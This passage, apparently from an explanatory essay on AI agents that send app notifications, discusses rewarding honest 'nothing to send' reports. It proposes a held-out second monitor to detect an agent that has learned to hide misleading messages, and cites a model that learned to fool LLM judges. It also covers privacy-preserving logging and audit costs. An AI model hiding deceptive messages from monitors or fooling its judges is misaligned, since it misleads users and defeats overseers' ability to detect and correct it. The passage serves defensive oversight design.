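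Hochberg proposes two alternatives. The company can stop rewarding misleading messages, whether or not anyone detects them, for example by no longer counting opens of security warnings. Or it can reward the agent for correctly reporting that nothing is worth sending, with spot checks to catch false reports. In the table's example, that reward would have to exceed 0.55 points. OpenAI has announced that its own models will similarly earn credit for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. It also leaves the training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, because it sees the same risk of teaching concealment.

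A company that penalises flagged messages should keep a second monitor that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. If the share of messages flagged by the training monitor falls from 9% to 1%, while the share flagged by the second monitor falls only from 9% to 6%, the agent has probably learned to hide some of its misleading messages. This test works only if the two monitors have different blind spots. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to fool one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never encountered fell by 30% to 34%. Another language model may therefore be a poor second monitor. The same tricks would work less well against user surveys or a check of each message against the facts.

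### Privacy and cost

A detailed notification log also reveals private details, since the times when someone opens notifications show when they sleep, and the notification chains show who their friends are. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A company can replace names with random codes, store the key separately, and record the type of a private message instead of its text. It might delete individual records after 90 days but keep weekly totals for each test group, which are enough to follow a year-long holdout.

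Records that nobody can change conflict with a user's right to have their data deleted. One solution is to encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the user asks for deletion. The entries stay in place, but nobody can read them.

Storage is cheap. Suppose an app decides once an hour whether to notify each of its 10 million users, and logs 500 bytes per decision. That is 120 gigabytes a day, or about 11 terabytes over 90 days, which would cost a little over $200 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The company could save most of that by keeping every record of a sent notification but only a random 1% of the decisions to send nothing, and counting each of those 100 times.

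Reviewing the records costs far more. If the app sends 10 million notifications a day and an AI auditor costs a tenth of a cent per message, checking all of them costs $10,000 a day. Checking 1% costs $100, but a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, people would need about 167 hours a day to review them. A random sample of 1,000 messages a day would produce about 50 false alarms, which one person could review in under two hours, and would still show whether misleading messages were becoming much more common.
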